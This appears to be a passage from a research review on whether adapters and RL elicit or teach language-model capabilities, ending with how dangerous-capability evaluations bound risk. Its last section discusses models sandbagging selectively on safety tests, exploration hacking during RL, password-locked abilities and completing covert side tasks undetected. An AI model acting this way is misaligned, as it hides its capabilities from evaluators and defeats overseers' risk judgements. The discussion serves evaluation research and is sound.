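To explain how one fixed set of vectors can produce a different answer for each key, Gröger and colleagues separated the vectors into two parts. They trained 24 shift adapters on 24 different tables that used the same 50 keys, then averaged the adapters. Averaging should largely cancel the entries and leave what the adapters had in common. With this average alone, the models answered as if they were reading from a table, but invented the entry 98% of the time.

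The researchers then kept the average fixed and trained a second set of vectors on the entries of one table. The models wrote ordinary text with the second set alone, but with the average and the second set together, they returned entries from whichever table the second set had been trained on. The average seems to elicit the frozen model's existing ability to look things up, and the second set teaches it the entries.

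A shift adapter can therefore match LoRA on a task and still have added something new to the model. The assumption that a constant can only amplify what is already there is wrong, or at least too simple.

### Whether unseen inputs settle the question

Gröger and colleagues distinguish "actualized" from "memorized" capacities by looking at inputs the adapter was not trained on. A capacity is actualized if a constant vector brings it out on those inputs, and memorized if the gain appears only on training items.

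The two kinds of behaviour differed clearly when there were few training examples. The researchers trained shift adapters on eight entries of the lookup table. The adapters correctly answered 28% of new prompts whose first letter was among the eight, and 0.1% of those with any of the other 18 letters. For a LoRA, the figures were 48% and 0%. But on new prompts, eight examples of a trait gave 59% of the gain from 80 examples, and eight examples of a transformation gave 68%.

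Averaging shift adapters trained on separate sets of eight examples should weaken their effect if each adapter mainly stores its own examples. On the traits, averaging instead raised the share of the full gain retained from 47% for a single adapter to 59%. On the lookup table, it lowered the share from 10% to 7%.

This is good evidence against rote memorisation, but it doesn't rule out teaching. One difficulty is deciding what counts as an unseen input. In the main experiment, the cipher adapters did well on prompts outside the training set because most of those prompts began with letters that were in it. The cipher therefore looks actualized if each whole prompt counts as an input, but memorised if each letter does. Gröger and colleagues knew to hold out letters because they had written the rule, but nobody has a list of the items that make up an ability such as finding faults in a program.

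A second difficulty is that a newly taught rule can also work on new inputs, as happened in another experiment in the same paper. The prompts were lists of one to twelve made-up words. A random table assigned one of three answers to each list length, so four words might call for the first answer and five for the third. Shift adapters trained on 10,000 lists were right on 93% to 100% of lists made from new words.

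By Gröger and colleagues' definition, this rule was actualized. But the table was random, so the models must have learned it in training. It has twelve entries with three possible answers each, which takes only about 19 bits to specify. The base model could evidently already track the number of words. A researcher could detect that the table was learned by leaving every list of, say, seven words out of the training data, but would first have to know that the answer depended on length.

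If a constant passes the unseen-inputs test, we can therefore conclude only that the base model is doing the computation that varies with the input. The constant may still contribute a key, a table or a labelling rule that the model never had.

### Predicting what a constant can do

Gröger and colleagues used the made-up words in an experiment on whether they could tell in advance from the base model what a shift adapter can learn. They trained linear probes to predict the right answer from the unadapted models' hidden states, then compared the probes with shift adapters trained on the same rules.

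For three rules, based on the first letter or the number of words, the probes were right 77% to 100% of the time and the shift adapters 70% to 100%. For the other three, based on the number of letters, the number of vowels or nothing at all, both stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing. The correlation between the probes' and adapters' scores was 0.98, mostly because of the gap between these two groups of rules. The probes had to learn the random tables from labelled examples, just as the adapters did, so the probes found only the information that a rule depends on in the base model, not the rule itself.

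On the vowel rule, LoRAs scored somewhat higher than shift adapters. The researchers trained LoRAs on two models whose shift adapters had scored 36% and 37%. The LoRAs scored 43% and 48% at rank 8, and 52% and 55% at rank 64. This training may have taught the models to count vowels to some extent, rather than eliciting an ability they already had. But the models may already have held the number of vowels in a form that a linear probe can't read, or have been able to count them by writing out the steps.

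### When a shift starts to work

At some point during pretraining, a model should acquire the abilities that a shift adapter later elicits. Gröger and colleagues looked for that point in OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published many intermediate versions. They repeated their comparison on 15 versions, ranging from one pretrained on 1 billion tokens to the finished model.

Adapters could elicit text classification earlier in pretraining than other abilities. After 9 billion tokens, a shift adapter raised average accuracy on three classification tasks from 57% to 86%. On the other 14 tasks, neither the shift adapter nor LoRA could beat always giving the most common answer. By 449 billion tokens, both could beat that baseline on all tasks but one.

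The two adapters differed much more when the task was to answer in a language with a non-Latin script, such as Thai or Bengali. For each script, the researchers trained the adapters on 160 answers from the finished model and counted the script as a success if most of 40 new answers used it. The table shows how many of 42 scripts each method produced over three runs.

| Method | After 9 billion tokens | After 105 billion tokens |
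|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 LoRA | 40 to 42 | 42 |
| LoRA's shared component only | 0 | 37 to 40 |
| LoRA without its shared component | 0 | 0 |
| Shift adapter | 7 to 8 | 38 to 41 |
| Two examples in the prompt | 6 to 13 | 17 to 21 |

At 9 billion tokens, the LoRA worked only with both components. By 105 billion, its shared component was nearly enough on its own, and a separately trained shift adapter did just as well. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the capacity formed between these two points, and that the earlier LoRA had added something the model lacked.

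The first conclusion may be too strong. In a separate set of runs at 9 billion tokens, the model produced 16 scripts when given two examples in the prompt and no further training, but only 5 or 6 with shift adapters. It could probably copy some characters from the examples, but it is unlikely to have copied whole answers. The model seems to have had some abilities that the shift adapters hadn't brought out, so a shift adapter's failure doesn't show that an ability is missing.

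It is also unclear what the model learned from the early LoRA. The 160 answers are very little to learn Bengali from. The scoring checked for the right script and obvious repetition, but not for grammar or correct answers, so a LoRA could succeed even if the model was far from fluent.

Later training makes behaviours easier to reach. For each of ten behaviours, Gröger and colleagues trained three shift adapters and tested a grid of 49 vectors on the plane through them. The share of vectors that produced at least half of the strongest effect averaged 13% after 449 billion tokens of pretraining, 40% in the finished pretrained-only model and about 80% after post-training. This fits Vergara-Browne and colleagues' earlier finding that longer programs hardly helped post-trained models.

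In some finished models, random changes to the weights can raise scores. Gröger and colleagues added random noise to all the weights of each model, 300 times at each of several strengths, which gave 1,800 versions per model. They kept the 20 versions that did best on 32 GSM8K problems and tested them on 64 other problems. In two Qwen models, 87% of the selected versions beat the original by at least 10 points, but the average across all 18 models was 20%. The noise contains no arithmetic, and choosing one version out of 1,800 adds at most 11 bits of information, so whatever improved, whether arithmetic or only the presentation of answers, must already have been in the model.

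### A rank-1 adapter for reasoning

Most of the tasks above have short answers, but Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) studied an adapter for long reasoning in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. They trained a rank-1 LoRA for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1 and compared it with full fine-tuning on the same solutions.

| Test | Base model | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovered |
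|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapter has several million parameters, too many for its size to be evidence that it elicits a capability the model already had, but it is easy to inspect. It adapts seven matrices in each of 64 layers, so a researcher can record everything it responds to as 448 numbers per token, one for each matrix.

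Ward and colleagues collected the passages on which each number was largest and had a language model describe what those passages had in common. One number was high on the word "Wait", which R1 often writes before it checks a step. Another was high on single-letter variables and exponents, and a third on the numbering of positions in molecules. The adapter responded more often than ordinary neurons in the base model to solutions, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that organise an argument. About 22% of the numbers had one clear meaning, roughly the same share as for the neurons.

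The adapter's MLP parts mattered more than its attention parts. When the attention parts were removed, the model did worse but still beat the base model. It did poorly on all three tests without the MLP parts, and fell below the base model on one. This agrees with what Thinking Machines found about which matrices to adapt.

These descriptions show when the adapter is active, but not what it causes. Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model along the adapter's directions and got inconclusive results. Steering had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the adapter's normal strength, and the model then tended to write "Wait" over and over. The study covers only one model.

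The adapter's responses to "Wait" and to mathematical symbols fit the idea that it builds on distinctions the base model already makes, but an adapter that taught a new method of reasoning could respond to them too. The case for elicitation therefore depends more on the small training set and on how much of the gap the adapter recovered than on these responses.

### Evidence that LoRA adds new directions

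Other researchers have found that LoRA does create something new inside the model. In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling (2026) trained LoRAs to decide which sense of a word a sentence uses, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or a business. They found that the adapters created new directions in the model's hidden states rather than reshaping those that already separated the senses. The new directions were concentrated in the middle layers and at the tokens that matter most for the task. They think this explains why the adapted models did well on text like the training data and had difficulty with other kinds.

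Mathematically, LoRA can produce either a change that varies from token to token or a push that is the same at every token. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) proves that a LoRA on the value matrices of attention, which determine what information tokens pass to one another, can add directions outside those the base model produces on a given prompt. The number of new directions can't exceed the adapter's rank or the number of independent directions the prompt supplies.

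New directions also appear in the weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues used the singular value decomposition to compare weight matrices before and after training. LoRA added strong new directions that resembled none of the original ones, while full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to existing ones. Hu and colleagues had reported almost the opposite. According to *Task-Specific Directions* (2024), they found that LoRA's update amplifies directions that the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasise.

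But a new direction in the weights may not give the model a new ability. When Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled the new directions down after training, performance on the trained task hardly fell, and the model got better at predicting ordinary text. Much of what training had added to the weights was apparently a side effect that damaged the model's other knowledge.

The word-sense result is harder to dismiss, because Wang, He and Ling looked for directions that separate right answers from wrong ones. Even so, a model that already uses "bank" correctly in both senses might need a new direction only to report the sense as a label. Training a shift adapter on some words and testing it on others would help show whether the LoRA taught the model to distinguish the senses or only to label them. If the shift adapter matched the LoRA on the new words, the base model would have to distinguish the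 senses already.

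## Whether the unadapted model could already solve the problem

If training only made a correct solution more likely, the base model should already produce that solution sometimes. To check, a researcher can collect the problems that a model solves only after training, then have the base model attempt each one many times. A correct solution among those attempts can't have come from training. The test uses only the base model's answers, so it works the same way whether training produced a small adapter or changed every weight.

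### How pass@k works

Researchers usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Since nobody knows p exactly, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k of the n answers would include a correct one:

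pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 0.5. The score for a test is the average over its problems.

The table shows pass@k for several success rates.

| Success rate per attempt | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
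|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 22.6% | 64.1% |
| 1% | 47.4% | 92.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

### Problems that training fixed

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could already solve problems that it only answered correctly after RL. They took 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong before RL and solved after it, then sampled 64 answers to each from the pre-RL model. It solved all 29 at least once. Pass@4 was 0.60 and pass@16 was 0.91, so most problems took far fewer than 64 attempts.

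Before RL, the base model solved these 29 problems in 23.5% of attempts on average. It had failed them at first because the researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives only one answer per problem. A useful comparison would be with the problems the model still got wrong after RL. If the base model also solved most of those within 64 attempts, its success on the 29 would be weaker evidence about what RL did.

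In another experiment, on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, most of the early gain came from the model learning to format its answers. The training rewarded a correct answer only if the model put it in a special tag or box. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%.

Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy in any format was 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model. Du and colleagues describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The percentages imply a test of about 120 problems, so the gain is about 13 problems, and some of it could be due to chance. Accuracy was also measured on a single attempt, so the model may only have become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Sampling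 the base model repeatedly on those 13 problems would help show whether it could already solve them.

Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised a base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached through RL without examples. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. Prompting therefore matched nearly all of RL's gain on GSM8K but only about a third of it on MATH-500. The rest could come from ability that these examples did not trigger, or from something the training added.

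Du and colleagues mention LoRA only for a 7-billion-parameter model, so the results on the smaller models appear to come from training all the weights.

### The argument that RL only sharpens

The current dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the mathematics models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, in which Zeng and colleagues had trained all the weights. In mathematics, the base and trained models received the same prompt, with no worked examples.

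The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

RL can raise a model's accuracy on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

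Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a base model's good answers more frequent, adds no new ways of reasoning, and eliminates some rare solutions. This effect is often called sharpening. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS.

They also checked whether the base models had reached correct answers by luck. On GSM8K, they read a base model's solutions to the hardest problems it could solve, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. For 24 of 25 such problems, at least one solution contained correct reasoning throughout. On the 2024 AIME, the figure was 5 of 6, after they excluded an ambiguous case. Luck is less of a concern in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of automatic tests. The base models overtook the trained ones there too.

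By contrast, models trained on a stronger model's solutions could solve problems that their base models could not solve even with many attempts. This control shows that pass@k can rise at large k when training supplies something new.

Average pass@k can fall even when the model improves on some problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL for 20 passes through a set of problems, sampling eight answers to each problem on each pass. If one answer in eight is correct, pass@256 for that problem is already practically 1, so more training on it can't raise its pass@256 but can make the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

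Chen and colleagues also followed individual problems. During training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. When the researchers trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's score on difficult tests.

The improvement after RL has been presented as evidence that RL can extend what a model can solve. But when none of the sampled answers is correct, the model has no correct answer to imitate, so this training could only make wrong answers less likely. The improvement is therefore at least as consistent with rare correct solutions becoming more frequent as with the model learning new ones.

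*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a similarly ambiguous result for a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in RL and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper describes the early phase both as expanding the model's reasoning boundary, which suggests teaching, and as unlocking latent capabilities, which suggests elicitation. The measurements are compatible with either.

### Adding a teacher's solutions

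Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, start from a weakness of a common form of RL. It samples a group of answers to each problem and calculates

advantage = (answer's reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer to a problem fails, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from the rewards on the problems that are hardest for it.

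Their method runs for three rounds, each with three steps.

1. They sample up to 256 answers to each training problem to find out how hard it is for the current model.
2. They fine-tune the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 to 43 problems that it rarely or never solves.
3. They run RL on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

Across five models and three mathematics tests, average pass@256 ended 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models, compared with 0.5 points below for ordinary RL. The base models had failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts, counting each model's failures separately, and 226 of these became solvable. Unsolved problems fell to 350 in total, so about 38 previously solvable problems became unsolved.

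This shows that a training process that includes RL can raise pass@k at large k, but the gain may have come from the teacher's solutions. Cai and colleagues compare the full method with the base models and ordinary RL, so we can't tell from their results how much the solutions contributed and how much the RL that followed did. They also don't say whether they trained adapters or all the weights.

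The starting scores are another concern. Cai and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 49.8% on MATH-500 with one attempt, while *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports 73.7% for the same model. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored only 15.2%. If answer format or length limits caused these low scores, training could make problems "solvable" without improving the reasoning. Cai and colleagues also list 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although its pass@256 scores imply about 53.

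Even with perfect scoring, some of the 226 problems might have been solved without any training. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row establish with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1.2%. If the base model's true success rate on a problem is 0.5%, it has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 72% chance of solving the problem in another 256. A second run of the base model would show how many of the 538 problems change status by chance.

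### Tool use and several rounds of searching

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that RL can do more when a model uses tools. They trained two rank-16 LoRAs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one with RL and one with SFT, using the same 200 questions. The RL adapter had about 40 million parameters. The model could search a collection of ten paragraphs for each question.

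The researchers extend pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of searching. T matters most for what they call bridge questions, such as "What nationality is this film's director?" The model has to find out who directed the film before it can look up the director's nationality. Comparison questions also need two searches, but neither search depends on the other.

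The table shows how many of 100 questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching where search was available.

| Type of question | Base model | SFT LoRA | RL LoRA | Newly solved with RL | No longer solved with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

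On bridge questions, the RL model did slightly worse than the base model with one attempt (33.5% versus 36.3%) but moved ahead as attempts increased. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern. Zhai and colleagues take the RL model's lead with more attempts as evidence that RL gave the model abilities it had lacked.

A net gain of four questions is weak support for that conclusion. Changes of about this size seem to occur without any relevant training, since the RL training included no mathematics, yet three mathematics problems became solvable and three became unsolvable. A version of the RL model saved 150 steps earlier solved only 78 bridge questions, one more than the base model. The difference between RL and SFT is more convincing. The RL model solved nine bridge questions that the SFT model did not, and the SFT model solved only one that the RL model did not.

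Zhai and colleagues' explanation is also closer to elicitation. They conclude that RL shifts probability towards search strategies the base model already uses, mainly by improving how the model reasons about what it finds. In the five newly solved bridge questions, the base model's first search found the right intermediate fact, but the model did not use it well in the next search. The training may have connected two skills that the base model rarely or never combined, which would count as teaching if no reasonable prompt could get the model to combine them.

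### Why training close to the base model reweights its answers

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a mathematical reason to expect sharpening. Many forms of RL penalise a model for moving away from its base version. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the base model's probability of giving the answer y, q(y) the trained model's probability, and R(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

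Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the base model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The first step is to find the best possible q. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives

q(y) = p₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

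where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The second step is to compare two answers, a and b. Z cancels, which leaves

q(a) / q(b) = [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] × e^((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Training therefore multiplies the base model's odds for each answer, so an answer that started at zero probability stays there, however high its reward.

Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and β is 0.2. Reweighting then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁵, or about 148. If the base model was right 1% of the time, its odds rise from 1:99 to about 1.5:1, so the trained model is right 60% of the time. On a problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts, the same multiplier raises the success rate to only about 0.015%, which would be hard to notice.

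In practice, no answer has a probability of exactly zero, because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some small probability. Li and Liu therefore use the idea of accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. They call a change within this set elicitation and a change to the set itself creation. They distinguish four regimes:

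1. In demonstration-covered elicitation, the base model already behaves in the desired way fairly reliably, and the training examples show that behaviour. Training makes it more consistent. Many changes of style and format are of this kind.
2. In tail reweighting, the base model produces the behaviour rarely, but often enough to find with more samples. Training makes it common. The 29 GSM8K problems belong here at the latest, and perhaps in the first regime.
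3. In barrier-crossing discovery, success requires a series of unlikely steps. If a solution needs ten steps and each has a 10% chance, a complete solution turns up once in ten billion attempts. Rewarding each step separately, or saving promising partial solutions, can make it reachable.
4. In unsupported regimes, the model gives the behaviour practically no probability and nothing in the training demonstrates it. The model needs new data, tools or another source of information.

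On this account, both SFT and RL can either elicit a capability or teach one. RL, for example, can help create a capability if training also includes search or outside information. Li and Liu also point out that comparing RL with SFT on ordinary examples can be unfair, because RL benefits from selecting rare successes. A fairer comparison would use SFT on correct answers selected in the same way.

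The derivation depends on keeping the trained model close to the base model, but this can still allow large changes. Zhai and colleagues report a KL divergence of roughly 4 to 15 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for each complete attempt. In principle, about 6.2 nats is enough to raise the chance of a correct answer from one in a million to one in two. A divergence of this size therefore doesn't guarantee that the base model could have found the answer in a few hundred samples. The KL penalty is also optional, as Yue and colleagues note, and the derivation doesn't cover training without it.

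Real training differs from the ideal solution in other ways too. Under the formula, two correct answers with equal rewards should keep their original proportions, but Chen and colleagues describe how RL tends to favour the correct answers that were already most common. The formula also applies only to prompts whose answers are rewarded in training. On new problems, the model's behaviour depends on how changes to its shared weights generalise.

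### Luck, budgets and suppression

A correct answer at large k may be luck. If a model guesses correctly 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would produce the correct answer within 256 attempts 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. A model that can narrow down the possibilities would do better, even if it could not solve the problem.

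Yue and colleagues read the solutions, which removes many lucky guesses, but reading is slow and they could do it only for a small selection. Comparing the base model with a model known to lack the skill would also help, as would using a lower k. Solving a problem in a quarter of attempts is much better evidence of a base model's ability than solving it once in 256.

The result also depends on conditions other than the number of attempts. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, the base model had 64 attempts at each of 100 bridge questions. It solved 3 without searching, 67 with one search and 76 with up to two. Solving 67 with one search is surprising because the questions are supposed to require two, and some of those answers may have been guesses or facts the model already knew. A different prompt, a longer limit on answers or more varied sampling could change the result again. A claim that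 the base model can't solve a problem is therefore meaningful only if it states these conditions.

A model that fails at large k may still have the ability, because suppression can keep it out of every sample, as some of the planted locks did. Independent attempts at the same prompt share whatever causes the suppression. If a model almost always begins with a short guess when it should work through the problem, even a thousand samples may all begin that way.

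For yes-or-no questions, a correct answer among many samples may not show that the model has the ability being tested. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen's probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. At those rates, "yes" would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time after an injection and 86% of the time without one. The ability being tested is telling these two cases apart, which pass@k on the injection trials alone does not measure.

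## What adapter elicitation tells a capability evaluation

Someone evaluating a model before release wants to know what other people could get it to do and how much effort that would take. The answer depends partly on where an ability came from, which is what elicitation researchers want to know. A latent ability may take only one good demonstration to bring out, as it often did with password-locked models. To add an ability that a model lacks, people need suitable data, which an expert may have to write if the skill is dangerous.

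Who could do this training depends on who has access to the weights. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with modest hardware can train an adapter. If they stay on the developer's servers, only its staff, customers of a fine-tuning service or anyone who steals the weights can do so, and everyone else has to rely on prompting.

### Floors and ceilings

If an adapter succeeds on a fair test, the evaluator knows that the model can reach that score with at most the amount of training used for the adapter. This holds whether the training elicited the ability or taught it, since an attacker could run the same training.

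A failed adapter is much weaker evidence than a successful one. It shows only that one method did not work with one set of data and settings. The demonstrations may have been poor, the learning rate wrong, or the suppression too strong for that kind of training. For example, Le and colleagues' rebuilt circuit-broken lock withstood every method they tried, although the model still had the ability.

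Successful elicitation gives a lower bound on a model's capability, but deciding that a model is safe to release usually requires an upper bound. If the best adapter in an evaluation scores 30%, that result supports an upper bound near 30% only if there is good reason to think that better attempts would not have scored much higher.

### What it takes to argue for a ceiling

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a 2025 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines what such an argument has to assume. It uses "elicitation" more strictly than usual, to mean a procedure that gives an upper limit on a model's performance in deployment. A model could exceed its test score because someone prompts or trains it better than the evaluators did, or because it behaves differently in deployment.

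The evaluator estimates an upper bound on what other people could achieve by comparing them with the testers. If 100 full-time contractors are more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent, their best result is a reasonable upper bound. When someone publishes a better technique, a developer that has kept its weights secure can repeat the test and respond. It can't do this for weights it has already released, and no team of testers can stand in for the whole research community.

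It is harder to bound what the model might do differently in deployment, because it may not show its full capabilities during the test. One method is to prompt a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* explains that evaluators need such models because ordinary ones often refuse questions about biological weapons or hacking.

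The helpful-only score can serve as a ceiling only if the developer knows how the model might underperform. The model might sandbag, be reluctant to cause harm, or imitate a person who would do the task badly. The developer also has to show that helpful-only training removed these habits. The training could plausibly remove a general reluctance to cause harm, which would appear throughout the training and be corrected. It is less likely to fix a model that holds back only on a few important tests, because the training might not include anything like them.

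The developer therefore needs separate evidence that such selective sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can come up with sandbagging strategies, whether its scores fit the trend of earlier models, and whether it does worse on harder problems, as expected. A sandbagging model would have difficulty passing all these checks. Its scores would look odd if it underperformed on only a few tasks, and engineers would try to train the problem away if it did so on many.

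The argument that models can't devise such strategies has weakened. In 2025, models could barely reason this way, according to the post. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing covert side tasks undetected. Those tests measure what the model can do when asked, so they don't show that it sandbags.

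The other method is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and test it on separate examples. This works only if a model that underperforms on the test would also underperform during training, where it can be corrected. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, which include colluding with other models. If the model sandbags only on collusion, there is no sandbagging during training to correct.

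When the training and test tasks differ, the training is less likely to have taught the tested skill, but more likely to have missed selective sandbagging. An evaluator can't fully avoid both risks with one split, and may want to use two.

Supervised training may fail to elicit a capability even when the training and test tasks are identical. The model trains on text that others wrote, but in the test it continues its own. If it can tell the difference, it could imitate the demonstrations faithfully and still underperform on the test. One remedy is to mix human-written passages into the model's own text at irregular points.

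The training also has to remove the underperformance it encounters. Redwood Research expects this to take few examples, since "do not sandbag" is a simple rule. But training may fail if there are too few demonstrations, or if the model holds back so rarely that correcting it hardly changes the loss. Redwood Research is more worried about these ordinary failures than about a very capable model interfering with its own training, though it mentions that this might happen too.

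RL can also fail through exploration hacking, in which the model avoids trying strategies that work, so training has nothing to reinforce. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) argues that a developer could make a stronger safety case if even RL failed to bring out a dangerous ability, but that a model that recognises the attempt could hide the ability this way. If overseers know a strategy that works, they can often respond by telling the model to try it and checking that it does.

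Evaluators can get some assurance that their methods work by testing them on models with deliberately locked abilities. These tests only cover abilities that someone has already seen the model use, so they can't show how well the methods would uncover an ability that nobody has observed.

### When nobody can demonstrate the skill

Training on demonstrations corrects underperformance only if the demonstrations are at least as good as the model's best work. Otherwise, a model that copies them perfectly still performs below its ability.

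This can happen before models are better than people at everything. A model might recognise the author of an anonymous account by their writing style, which a hurried human tester could easily miss. Models may also do best with methods that people would not use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to work like the experts could make them worse.

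The error can be large. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on a weaker model's answers, an evaluator who had only those answers and no password would often have badly underestimated the models.

The people writing demonstrations can partly compensate by working slowly, perhaps spending a week on an example of something the model does in five minutes. This helps when the model is faster or slightly better than they are, but not when they have no idea what a better answer would look like.

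RL requires only a way to recognise a good answer. For example, a program can check whether code passes its tests even if nobody on the evaluation team could have written the code. Ryd and colleagues found that even a much weaker supervisor can be enough when supervised training comes before RL.

Tasks such as planning research or persuading someone may have no reliable automatic check, and human graders may not be able to tell a model's best effort from a mediocre one. If an adapter fails to elicit strong performance on such a task, that is then only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, and the evidence gets weaker as models improve relative to their graders.

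### How developers and outside testers elicit capabilities now

Several evaluations published in late 2026 rely mainly on prompting models that have had safeguards removed. For its tests on known biological weapons, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 because the ordinary model tended to refuse. That snapshot scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores over 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a virology exam with images, compared with an expert average of 0.221.

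These scores are lower bounds on capability, but they were enough for a decision here because Anthropic already treats its models as possibly able to give significant help with known weapons and applies safeguards to match. Fine-tuning might have raised the scores, but it would not have changed that conclusion.

To make its judgement about new kinds of weapons, Anthropic needed an upper bound on what Mythos 5.1 could do. It concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts a team would need to develop such a weapon, because the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only experts would catch. The company lists evidence from expert red teaming, automated tests and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. All three methods test the model by prompting it, without training it on the task.

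Prompting may not have brought out everything the model could do. The helpful-only model still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Some of Anthropic's scientists found that they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions in a way that got useful answers. Removing safeguards may also make a model worse in some ways, since Anthropic suspects that the helpful-only version was more prone to faults such as overoptimistic plans.

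Anthropic also looked for sandbagging by having another model grade 800 transcripts from its biology and hacking tests. None scored above 1 out of 10 for considering or carrying out sandbagging. This is reasonable evidence against sandbagging by a model that writes about holding back, but weaker evidence against sandbagging by one that behaves like a password-locked model, whose answers look like honest but weak attempts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

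The practice extends beyond biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that Anthropic used a helpful-only variant for the test on covert influence campaigns. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running models without their cyber safeguards as standard for hacking evaluations. Developers can also put considerable effort into prompts. To test whether Mythos 5.1 could complete harmful side tasks unnoticed, Anthropic ran an automated search for the most effective system prompts and reported each model's best result.

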